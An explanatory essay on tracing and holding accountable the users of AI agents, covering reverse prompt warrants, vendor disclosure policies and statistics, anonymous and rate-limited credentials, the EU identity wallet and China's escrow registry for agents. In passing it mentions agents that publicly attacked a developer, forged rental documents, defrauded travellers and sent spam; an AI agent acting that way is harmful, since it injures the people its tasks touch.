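American investigators have already made a similar request. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes how an undercover agent was talking to the unidentified administrator of websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and the replies. The government obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over information about whoever had entered those prompts, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

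Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, calls this a reverse prompt warrant. A reverse warrant uses evidence to find an unknown suspect, instead of seeking evidence about a named one. Pfefferkorn considers this one properly limited, because the prompts and long replies were so specific that they almost certainly matched only one account. They worked much like an exact marker, except that the suspect had supplied them.

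The worry is about searches that cover many accounts. Pfefferkorn (2026) reasons in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a similar one. EFF argues that AI companies should resist such bulk searches because a valid warrant must describe specifically what the police may search.

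The closest Supreme Court decision, *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026), concerns phones. Police investigating a robbery obtained a geofence warrant, which covers every phone near a place at a certain time. Google searched its location records in stages and gave the police three names. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though they obtained only about two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

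A marker search also covers many customers' records within a time window, so police in the United States would probably need a warrant for one. It is less clear whether a judge could write a valid warrant. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson objected that no judge had supervised the stages in which Google and the police narrowed the list, which left too much to their discretion. A vendor that returned 106 ranked accounts and then discussed with the police which ones to open would be open to the same objection.

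Vendors can also make such searches impossible. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn, and Google then changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. An AI company that did the same with its logs would protect its customers from reverse searches, but it would also take the marker search away from victims of harmful agents.

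### How vendors answer governments

Without a marker search, investigators must use the vendors' ordinary procedures, which assume that they already know the account. A policy from OpenAI (2026), in force since January 1, requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A police officer who knows only what an agent did cannot easily meet that condition. The 2025 warrant in effect met it by quoting the prompts.

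In the United States, OpenAI requires at least a subpoena to disclose details such as a name, email address or payment record, and a warrant to disclose content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced. The account details may be enough to identify the account holder, and a subpoena is generally easier to get than a warrant. Pfefferkorn argues that federal law on stored communications already requires a warrant for prompts and replies. The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, mentions a subpoena, court order or warrant but doesn't specify which is needed for each kind of data.

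Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get their service from OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by an Irish judge before it discloses their data. Police outside Ireland must go through diplomatic or other government channels, so logs kept only briefly may be deleted before the order arrives. American agencies can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek an order, but only if they already know which account to preserve.

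Anthropic encourages agencies to go directly to the business that uses its models wherever possible. This spares Anthropic from handing over a customer's data, but it doesn't help when the police are trying to identify the customer.

The number of requests is small but growing quickly:

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
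| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The latest figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI's total rose from 71 requests to 794 in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 requests for account details, but only one of ten emergency requests. In the same period, Anthropic provided data in response to both of its content requests and seven of its 20 requests for account details.

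The categories don't separate requests about a known suspect from requests to identify an unknown one, so the growth in requests doesn't show how often governments use vendors to trace someone. The table also excludes US national security demands, which companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

Both companies say they notify users when a government requests their data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. In a marker search, staff could review customers' sessions without triggering this notice. If a vendor searched 1,000 sessions, reviewed 106 and disclosed one, it would have no disclosure to report to the other 105 customers. The vendor could tell them afterwards that its staff had looked at their sessions, but Chocron and colleagues do not include this among their safeguards.

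### Complaints from victims and referrals to the police

A private victim has fewer options than a government. A hotel could sue and serve a subpoena, but it would have to pay a lawyer and would still need to work out which vendor to approach. OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for such civil requests and notifies users before disclosing their data where this is legally possible and appropriate.

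Complaining to the vendor costs less, but vendors' reporting channels may not suit the problem. Anthropic invites reports of safety issues with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. A researcher who has found a flaw in the model can supply that detail, but a hotel cannot replicate what an agent did on a stranger's instructions. The hotel's useful evidence is a time and a distinctive piece of text, which a marker search would use.

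Vendors also go to the police on their own initiative. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases of possible violence to the authorities from July to September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says it refers cases when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and that trained staff review what its automated systems flag. It did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

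These referrals begin with something the vendor noticed in its own logs, so they don't help a victim whose complaint begins with an agent's behaviour. They do show how much a vendor's records can matter. Rijo describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a farmer, who spent 54 days in custody. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the model's output would be more serious in a case involving an agent, because that output contains the instructions the software carried out.

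## Proving that an agent is accountable without naming its user

Marker searches, registers and operators' logs all depend on a company or agency that can look up who the user is. An anonymous credential lets an agent show that it meets a condition without letting anyone trace its visit to a service back to a person. An issuer checks a person once and signs a statement about them. The person's agent later proves to a service that it holds such a statement. Neither the service nor the issuer can tell which holder the proof came from, even if they compare records.

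Services want this kind of proof mainly to limit the number of requests they receive. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that agents from one AI platform share network addresses and software, so a website that blocks one abusive agent may also block the platform's other customers. Requiring accounts would let the website tell customers apart, but it would also link each customer's requests. *STAR* (2026), a proposal for a rate limiter built on secure hardware, gives the example of an AI service for health questions. The service has to cap each person's requests because each request costs money, but it should not be able to link a patient's questions to one another.

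### Signing a token without seeing it

Researchers created Privacy Pass in 2018 for users of Tor, a network that hides where people connect from. These users kept having to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. Privacy Pass lets them solve one puzzle and receive several tokens to spend on later visits. It relies on a blind signature, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the 1980s. A simplified version with small numbers works like this:

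1. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 private.
2. The agent's software picks a token number, 5, and a blinding number, 2. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33.
3. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token. It signs the 7 by computing 7⁷ mod 33 = 28.
4. The software divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
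5. Later the agent shows a service the pair 5 and 14. The service confirms that 14³ mod 33 = 5 and that nobody has used token 5 there before.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the service sees 5 and 14. Other token numbers, blinded differently, would also have reached the issuer as 7, so the issuer cannot match the two pairs. Real systems use numbers of about 600 digits so that nobody can work out the private number.

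The number of tokens each person gets sets the rate limit. Cloudflare proposes that AI platforms vouch for their own users. A user would log in to the platform, which might allow 100 tokens an hour, and the agent would use one token per request. A platform that allowed too many tokens would risk losing the issuer's trust. The tokens do not hide the user from the platform.

Privacy Pass is already in wide use. According to Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), Apple uses it to admit people to its private AI servers without linking their activity to their identity, and the search company Kagi uses it for private searches. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that Cloudflare handles billions of tokens a day. Mozilla notes that these systems work partly because a few companies agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

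Tokens have drawbacks for busy agents. Each token works once, so an agent that makes 1,000 requests needs 1,000 signatures. If the agent uses the same token at two services, the services can link the visits. A service that catches an abuser can refuse that request but cannot cancel the abuser's remaining tokens.

### What a zero-knowledge proof does

The holder of a reusable credential needs a way to prove that they have a signature without showing it, because the signature would be a permanent identifier. They can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

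Suppose an agent's secret is 7, and it has published 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. A service wants to know whether the agent has the secret that produced 13.

1. The agent picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The agent computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3.
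4. The service checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ mod 23. Both sides come to 8.

An agent that did not know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The service learns nothing about the 7 because the random 4 masks it. Anyone could produce numbers that pass the check by choosing the challenge and answer first and working backwards, so a recording of the exchange contains nothing the service could not have made up alone. With numbers this small, the service could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use numbers of more than 70 digits. The agent in a real system also usually derives the challenge from a hash so that it can send the whole proof in one message.

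In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an efficient way to apply such proofs to credentials. The issuer signs a list of facts together with a secret that only the holder knows. The holder can then prove that they have the issuer's signature on a list that includes, for example, the entry "adult". BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, do the same with one short signature on the whole list. The IETF is writing a specification for them.

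Such credentials can have two separate privacy properties. Selective disclosure lets the holder show one fact and hide the others, such as a name and date of birth. Unlinkable presentation makes two proofs from the same credential look unrelated by using fresh random numbers in each. With only selective disclosure, an agent could hide every field but show the same signature to an airline and a clinic, which could then match their records.

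### At most ten requests today

Suppose a job board accepts up to ten applications a day from each adult and does not want names until an employer is interested. An applicant's agent has to prove that it acts for a verified adult and that this is at most its tenth application today.

1. The applicant shows an identity document to an issuer once. The agent's software generates a secret, k, and the issuer signs it in concealed form along with the word "adult" and an expiry date.
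2. For each application, the agent picks a number i from 1 to 10 that it has not used that day, and computes a tag, T = H(k, job board, date, i), where H is a hash function.
3. The agent sends T with a zero-knowledge proof of several facts at once. It holds a current credential from this issuer that says "adult", T comes from the secret in that credential and today's date, and i lies between 1 and 10.
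4. The job board checks the proof and looks for T in its list of tags received that day. If T is new, the board accepts the application.

Ten values of i produce ten tags, so an eleventh application must repeat one, and the board will reject it. The board never sees k or i, so it cannot tell whether two tags came from one applicant or two, or whether an application was somebody's first or tenth. A clinic would receive different tags, and so would the job board the next morning.

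The number of other credential holders limits the applicant's anonymity. If the issuer has signed credentials for five people, the board knows that the applicant is one of those five.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a scheme of this kind, called ARC. ARC hides the request number and uses a tag to expose repeats, though its formula differs from the one above. An agent that exceeds its limit also loses its privacy, because two requests with the same tag visibly come from the same credential.

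Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), a related design, use a credential with a hidden balance. At each use, the service confirms that enough credit remains and issues a replacement with a lower balance, without learning the old or new balance. If a request looks like an attack, the service can cut the agent off by withholding the replacement. The agent must wait for each replacement before sending its next request, whereas an agent with an ARC credential can send many requests at once.

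Cloudflare measured the costs of both designs against two kinds of single-use token. These are the figures for 1,000 requests:

| Scheme | Data exchanged to issue | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Agent sends with each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-signature tokens | 512 KB | 2.7 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 300 bytes |
| Faster tokens that need the issuer's private key to check | 64 KB | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 96 bytes |
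| ARC | 0.7 KB | 0.001 seconds | 0.74 seconds | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.3 KB | 0.0003 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 1,867 bytes |

The multi-use credentials need far less data at the start but more computing at every request. Even ACT takes the service less than 2 milliseconds per request, which is trivial for a job application but might matter to a website that handles millions of requests an hour. A service also needs the issuer's private key to check ARC and ACT credentials, so both suit a company that issues credentials for its own network better than a group of unrelated businesses.

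The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on standardizing ARC on July 22, 2026, according to the history page for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The group could not develop an attractive version that would keep users unlinkable against an attacker with a quantum computer. Without that protection, an observer could save proofs today and link them years later, so the group is looking for alternatives that have it.

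### Companies that vouch for people they already know

Issuers of anonymous credentials have to check for something scarce, or an abuser could collect thousands of credentials. In 2026, Mozilla began designing a system called PACT with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. Its issuers, called anchors, would be companies that already have a relationship with the user, such as a VPN provider the user pays for or a website where the user has a long-standing account.

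The anchor gives the user's browser an endorsement. When a website asks, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance, similar to ACT. The website learns that one of the anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one, because knowing which service someone subscribes to reveals something about them. The balance can rise with good behaviour and fall with abuse.

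Agents fit into this design in two ways. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the draft behind PACT, describes an agent that presents its user's credential. The website cannot tell from the credential whether the person or the agent is acting. If the agent breaks the rules, the user's balance falls, so the user is penalized even though the website never learns who they are. Alternatively, the agent's operator can act as an anchor for its own agents, which lets websites treat them as a separate group.

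Suppose each credential allows 200 requests before a website cuts it off. An abuser who has collected endorsements for five credentials can then make at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 abusive requests to that website.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply the same architecture to bots in general. They note that a website that accepts anonymous bots can set rate limits and admit only bots that meet a condition, but it can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot did. They also found an apparent flaw in the companion draft that specifies the protocols. The code that prevents someone from using an endorsement twice does not seem to depend on the website, so an agent might be unable to use one endorsement at several sites.

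These designs don't hide network addresses or timing. If a browser fetches an endorsement only when a website asks for one, the anchor and the website could match the two events by their timing. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore discourage fetching endorsements on demand. Both drafts are early work, and Rescorla and Barnes say theirs has not had significant security analysis.

### Personhood credentials

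Someone can have several subscriptions and email addresses, so these anchors limit abuse only loosely. In 2024 Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer would give an eligible person at most one. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes the proposal as a concept that had not been deployed, although other researchers formalised the mathematics in 2026.

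Deployed systems that check for unique people have needed their own way to enroll them. World scans people's irises with a purpose-built device and says it has verified about 18 million people. Porcelli suggests relying on European governments instead, because they already issue each resident one digital identity. A person's wallet would show that identity to a single issuer, which would return a limited number of blind tokens. The person's browser or agent would then spend one at each website.

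A personhood credential does not prove that a person is operating the account. Adler and colleagues acknowledged that someone could hand a verified account to an AI agent. Porcelli's design lets an agent act within its user's quota, so websites would block only programs that no person vouches for.

### The EU wallet and its critics

Every EU member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet holds a government-signed set of identity data, and its user can choose which fields to disclose. On request, it must also generate a pairwise pseudonym for a service. From December 24, 2026, any service must register to query a wallet.

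The law bars issuers from obtaining data that lets them track or link what users do, as quoted in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026). It also requires techniques that ensure unlinkability, though the English text said "unlikeability" until a correction in April 2025.

The wallets being built fall short of this. Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *SoK*, note that current proposals use classic digital signatures and would benefit greatly from anonymous credentials. A classic signature looks the same every time the wallet shows it, so two services can match it. Under the planned remedy, the issuer supplies a batch of copies, each with its own signature, and the wallet uses each copy once. That prevents services from matching their records, but the issuer has seen every copy. In *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (II)*, Spain's data protection authority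 (AEPD) gives the example of an issuer of over-18 credentials that stores the unique values in each one. If a service shared those values with the issuer, the issuer could look up the holder.

In *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF #200*, a group of researchers said they saw no way to fix the proposed design to meet all the regulation's privacy requirements, because its cryptography was not designed for such requirements. They called for a larger redesign.

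A newer scheme called Longfellow can prove, in under a second on a phone, that a wallet holds a valid identity document with an ordinary signature, so issuers would not have to change anything. According to Porcelli, as of October 2026 the EU's reference software library offered these proofs as an option for face-to-face use, but the reference wallet app did not enable them. The published version must also disclose at least one field.

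If a service blocks one of the wallet's pseudonyms, the same person may soon return under another, because a user may hold several at one service or delete one and get a new one. The European Commission has discussed a pseudonym that limits how many identities a person can have, partly as a defence against troll farms. The requirements still include it, but the current design does not support it.

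Moro argues in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* that anonymous credentials have been adopted slowly partly because new cryptography has to fit existing technology, organisations and business relationships, which are hard to change. Market obstruction and indifference to privacy don't fully explain this. Until the cryptography fits, an agent that uses a wallet to prove its user's age will probably leave evidence that the issuer and the service could combine to identify the user.

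### When nobody can recover the name

A rate limit does little against a single harmful act. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did so in one blog post, which any reasonable quota would have allowed. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that even perfect monitoring of an anonymous actor can leave nobody to sue. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse.

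Even exclusion can fail if the harm is discovered late. Suppose a landlord discovers a forged reference a week after an agent submitted it. The landlord cannot lower that agent's balance, because nothing connects the old application to any credential the agent presents now. Porcelli describes the same gap, in which a website cannot report a visitor and an issuer cannot see one. A pairwise pseudonym that the agent derives inside the proof and keeps for a fixed period would partly close this gap. The landlord could then refuse that pseudonym, but would still have no one to claim damages from.

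Defenders of anonymous credentials can reply that most requests never lead to a claim. Spam, excessive scraping and repeated login attempts do harm because there are so many of them, and a quota limits that number directly. Services can ask for more identification when the stakes are higher. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to people needing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A hotel, for example, could let agents stay anonymous until they book. For dealings in between, an issuer could keep the user's name on record and disclose it only under a legal order, though someone might misuse that record.

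### Renting a credential

A service that can't identify a credential's holder can't tell when the holder has lent or sold it. This happened on Idena, a network that verified people through tests they all took at the same time. Hidden pools took control of the network, most of them run by people who at best paid participants for the use of their keys. Porcelli cites research by Ohlhaver and colleagues, who found that 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022.

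Quotas make this trade expensive but don't prevent it. If a service allows ten messages a day per credential, a spammer who wants to send 10,000 a day needs 1,000 credentials, which would cost $25,000 at $25 each. The $25 price is only illustrative. Porcelli reports it as the median payment on a marketplace where agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud. The same credentials would work at every other service that accepts them, so the spammer could spread the cost across services.

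Cryptographers have proposed stronger deterrents. One design reveals a token's owner only after too many uses, which exposes people who rent out their tokens heavily but keeps honest users anonymous. Another lets a buyer steal the seller's secret, which makes selling risky. Neither is part of Privacy Pass, and both might punish someone whose agent leaked its credential to a thief.

### Issuers as gatekeepers

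Once services expect a credential, whoever issues it decides who can use those services. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, keep visits unlinkable but require the manufacturer to confirm that a device runs approved software. Mozilla objects that wider use would make web access depend on expensive hardware from a few companies. Google abandoned a more intrusive scheme, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Cloudflare says "we should stop" if people anywhere could not build their own device and browser and still get access under such a system.

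In Porcelli's design, a government issuer that revoked someone's digital identity would also stop them from getting new tokens, although tokens already issued would work until the period ended.

PACT lets many companies act as anchors and lets each website choose which to trust. It also hides which anchor vouched for a visitor, so a website cannot favour one company's customers over another's. But the website then has to give all newcomers the same initial access, probably at the level its weakest anchor justifies, and it will struggle to notice an anchor that vouches for abusers. Mozilla suggests computing each anchor's share of abuse from encrypted reports, but the July draft by Schlesinger and colleagues has only a placeholder for that part. Rescorla and Barnes would like bots to need only a small number of credentials, which also favours having fewer issuers.

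These systems would disadvantage people whom no issuer accepts. The EU wallet leaves out residents of non-EU countries and anyone without a suitable phone or other personal device. Accepting several kinds of evidence, such as a phone number or an old email account, would include more people, but an attacker can buy those too. Mozilla's fallback for visitors without an endorsement is today's CAPTCHAs and account creation. Porcelli cites tests in which programs solved one common CAPTCHA every time, with no more attempts than people needed, while the puzzles had become harder for people. A website that relied on this fallback would either admit bots or keep making the puzzles harder for visitors without credentials.

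## Pseudonyms that only a legal order can resolve

With identity escrow, a rental applicant's agent shows the landlord only a pseudonym. A third party holds the information that links the pseudonym to a legal person, and releases it only through a set legal procedure. If the landlord learns a week later that the applicant's documents were forged, that procedure can provide a name, which an anonymous credential cannot. The cryptographers Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank wrote about identity escrow in 1998.

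The American drone register works a little like this, but the FAA holds both the serial numbers and the names, so its staff can match them whenever the agency's rules allow. A stronger form of escrow divides the information so that no single holder can find the name. In July 2026, He and colleagues described a national system of this kind that China has built for AI agents.

### Two agencies and one reference number

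The people who describe the Chinese system also run it. The first author heads Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and part-owns the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for state bodies, including two that run parts of it. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the system and must rely on their description. Their account is good evidence of what the designers intended, but weaker evidence of how the system behaves.

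Three state bodies divide the work. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, operates a national service that verifies people's identities online. The State Information Center, which is under the government's economic planning commission, keeps the records about agents. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages web addresses ending in .cn, gives each agent an address.

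Connecting an agent to its owner takes five steps:

1. The owner opens the Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's service. The ministry checks their identity and scans their face. It does this only once, however many agents the person adds later.
2. The ministry tells the Center that the person is real and sends it a pairwise reference, a number that stands for that person only at the Center.
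3. The Center issues the person a digital identifier and files it under the reference number.
4. The owner installs a connector, which is software from the Center, on the computer, phone or cloud account where the agent runs. The agent creates a private key and registers the matching public key with the Center.
5. The Center issues a credential that links the public key to the owner's identifier. The credential contains neither the name nor the reference number. CNNIC adds an address that looks like an email address.

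When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, the connector uses the credential to make a new proof that the agent belongs to a verified person. The service checks and stores the proof, so each of these calls has its own record. Agents can also sign their messages. The process is similar for companies, but the Center verifies them against the state's business registration data.

| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
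|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the owner's name | Anything about the agent |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the owner's identifier, and the agent's key and address | The owner's name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location online | Any link to the owner |
| A service the agent calls | The agent's address and a proof of each call | The reference number and the owner's name |

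Suppose an agent persuades a traveller to pay a deposit for a flat that does not exist, and the booking site has stored the agent's proof. A court or another legal authority orders the Center to look up the agent, and the Center hands over the number 4471. The authority then orders the ministry to look up 4471, and the ministry supplies a name. Only the authority can link the agent to that name, because the Center never learns who 4471 is and the ministry never learns which agent was involved.

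This arrangement protects the owner better than a simpler register would. A thief who copied the Center's database would find no names, and the booking site has no name to sell or to disclose in a lawsuit. Under the Estonian draft, by contrast, one shared register would connect each agent code to a person.

The separation may be weaker in a criminal case. Police investigate fraud, and their own ministry already holds the names. If investigators can use those names without a contested order, the Center is the only outside body that has to cooperate.

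### The launch and the national standard

He and colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. They promised to report afterwards how many agents people had registered and how often authorities had traced one, as far as government secrecy rules allow. By early December there was no clear public sign that the system had opened, though other Chinese agent-identity projects had made news in those months.

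China's market regulator released the country's first national standard for connecting AI agents on June 26. It aims to bring all agents under a unified framework for managing identity, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). Its seven parts cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and the use of tools (第一财经, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, 2026). In July the organisers issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in priority industries.

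The standard is advisory. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) describes its parts as guiding technical documents, though it counts eight of them instead of seven. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University.

The standard and the Center's system have overlapping purposes, but nothing published shows that one implements the other. Neither Cao nor 第一财经 mentions the State Information Center or the police ministry's identity service. The standard's backers want each agent to have a unique, traceable code, while the Center's system hides the owner from everyone without a legal order. A code could be traceable and still hide its owner if the escrow were the only way to link it to a person. The press reports do not say who can look up the owner of one of the 2,000 codes.

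Two other networks offer similar services. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, began a trial of its network in Xiamen on September 18, after one in Beijing. The network registers agents, verifies their identities and helps them find one another, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). In October CNNIC, which issues the addresses in the escrow system, launched a separate platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes it as relying on domain names, two sets of certificates and a transparency log.

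A Chinese company could therefore end up with several identities for one agent. Escrow protects its users' privacy only at services that accept the Center's credential and don't also demand one that reveals the owner. According to He and colleagues, registration with the Center is voluntary under current law, but the pressure to register will grow as more services require proof.

### Whether a remedy needs a name

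The case for escrow is a legal one. He and colleagues maintain that when an agent commits fraud, breaks a contract or injures someone, the victim has a legal remedy only if the action can be reliably traced, under due process, to a specific legal person. Monitoring alone doesn't give the victim anyone to sue, and a bad reputation warns future customers without compensating people already harmed. Preventive controls stop a lot of harm, but some always gets past them, and the people it affects still need someone to sue.

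The argument is convincing for lawsuits that seek damages. The traveller who paid for the non-existent flat wants the money back, and a court cannot order "an agent" to return it. But many victims don't need a lawsuit, so prevention, reputation and monitoring achieve more than the argument implies.

If the traveller in New York had set a limit with the card company, the agent could not have charged the suite, and there would be no loss to dispute. Prevention also works better against small harms to many people. If an agent sends 10,000 unwanted messages and each takes its reader ten seconds, the readers together lose about 28 hours, but no single reader would hire a lawyer over ten seconds. A quota would stop the agent after the first few messages.

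A deposit can also compensate a victim without identifying anyone. A landlord could require an applicant's agent to place a deposit with a neutral party, which would pay the landlord if an arbitrator found that the documents were forged. The deposit would cover losses only up to its amount, and honest applicants would have to tie up money they may not have.

Monitoring and reputation can be enough when the victim only wants the agent to stop. Scott Shambaugh asked nothing more of the matplotlib agent's operator, and knowing the operator's name would have helped only if the operator had refused.

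A name doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the defendant may be abroad or have no money. A lawyer's fees could easily exceed the disputed part of the New York bill, which is 3 × ($1,350 − $450) = $2,700. The hotel would also do better to pursue the travel company, whose name it already knows, than the traveller behind the agent.

He and colleagues accept that the other approaches are valuable and that escrow weakens them. Because a platform cannot recognise a banned owner, that person can register another agent and return. Misconduct by one agent also does not damage the reputation of the owner's other agents.

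The Center can repair some of this by revoking credentials. Services check a proof at each call, so a revoked agent fails at its next call to any service that requires one. The Center can also cut off all of a person's agents without knowing the person's name. It may revoke credentials only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, but no technical control enforces that rule. He and colleagues do not specify which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

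There is also a tension in the paper's account of what tracing is for. Its main examples of harm that needs a remedy include broken contracts and other civil wrongs, but it also warns that tracing could spread beyond serious crime to uses such as civil disputes. If courts allow tracing only for serious crime, the traveller with a hotel bill gets no help. If they allow it in any contract dispute, people will lose their anonymity over ordinary disagreements, and a company could start a weak lawsuit just to learn who a critic is.

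A victim also cannot search for the owner independently. He and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that any tool that let victims find owners would also let curious companies find them. The restriction disadvantages people whose complaints the authorities consider too small to pursue.

### Weaknesses the builders admit

The largest weakness is that one state controls both halves. Different parts of the Chinese government supervise the ministry and the Center, but a state authority that can compel both can identify anyone, and nothing in the software blocks an improper order. He and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the system makes identification take more effort and leave more of a trail, but does not prevent it.

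The Center can log each number it hands over, and the ministry can log each number it looks up, but no one can currently combine the two logs to see the whole trace. An auditor who could combine them would hold both sets of records, which the design tries to avoid. Only the authority could notify the owner, because neither agency knows that it has helped to identify a particular person as the owner of a particular agent.

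He and colleagues suggest regular reviews of who may trace and why, published totals of traces, and an independent oversight body that could demand both logs. None of these exists yet. Publishing the totals would be a useful first step because it would show a jump from 50 traces a year to 50,000 without revealing anyone's name.

The Center can also link all of a person's agents. If someone runs one agent for medical appointments and another for job applications, both are filed under 4471. The Center knows that one person owns both, though not who, and a single order to the ministry would reveal the name. Giving each agent a separate reference number would prevent this linking, but would make it harder to cut off all of a dishonest owner's agents at once. He and colleagues do not choose between the two designs.

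Services can link an agent's calls too, because its address is the same everywhere and works as a global ID. The system would not give them the owner's name, but they may learn it anyway if the agent keeps booking appointments for one household.

Sub-agents that an agent starts through the same connector share its private key, which makes attribution less precise. If one of them books the wrong flight, only the owner's logs could show which one was at fault.

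Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. A fraudster can pay a student to scan their face and then register agents in the student's name, so a trace that worked perfectly would identify the student. Because the ministry scans each face only once, one recruit's identity could be used to register hundreds of agents. He and colleagues expect a black market in such identities, since other systems that required real names have created one. Personhood credentials have the same weakness, but the stand-in faces more serious consequences here, because the police would come to them first.

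### Requiring several holders to cooperate

Cryptography can divide the power to identify someone without relying only on the separation between agencies. In a threshold scheme, n parties each hold a share of a secret key. Any k of them can use the key together, and fewer than k learn nothing.

The simplest version, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the person setting up the scheme chooses a random slope of 3. All sums use the remainder after dividing by 11:

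f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11

Three parties each receive one point on the line: f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two points determine the line, so any two parties can work out the secret, f(0) = 7. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible value from 0 to 10 there is a line through that party's point.

In an identity escrow, the secret would be a key that decrypts an encrypted copy of the owner's name. The agent would show the encrypted name with a zero-knowledge proof, as in an anonymous credential, that the encrypted name matches the one the issuer verified. To learn the name, a court would go to k of the key holders. In practical schemes, each holder uses its share to do part of the decryption and never reveals the share. Otherwise, the first trace would expose the whole key, and later traces would no longer need the holders' cooperation.

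A threshold scheme, which needs only some of its holders to cooperate, can guard against improper traces and still carry out proper ones. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of giving in to an improper demand and a 5% chance of being unable to answer a proper order. If a trace needs both of two holders, an improper trace succeeds 0.25% of the time and a proper one fails almost 10% of the time. If it needs any three of five, both figures are about 0.12%.

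These figures depend on the holders being independent. If all five answer to the same government, one order could compel them all, and the chance of an improper trace would be close to the chance that the government gives that order. Spreading the shares among a court, a privacy regulator, a bar association and organisations abroad would make the holders more independent, but a government would have to agree to it.

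He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than their own. They argue against using one because managing and replacing keys across national institutions would take work, too few key holders might respond to a valid order, and the state would probably appoint the holders anyway. The best explanation for their choice, though, is convenience. They built on the ministry's existing service, which already returned a reference number instead of a name, and they would have had to redesign that service to use a threshold scheme.

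They do claim that forcing two agencies to act has one advantage over a purely cryptographic trace, because it leaves official records that the trace might not. The advantage seems small, since threshold holders can keep records too.

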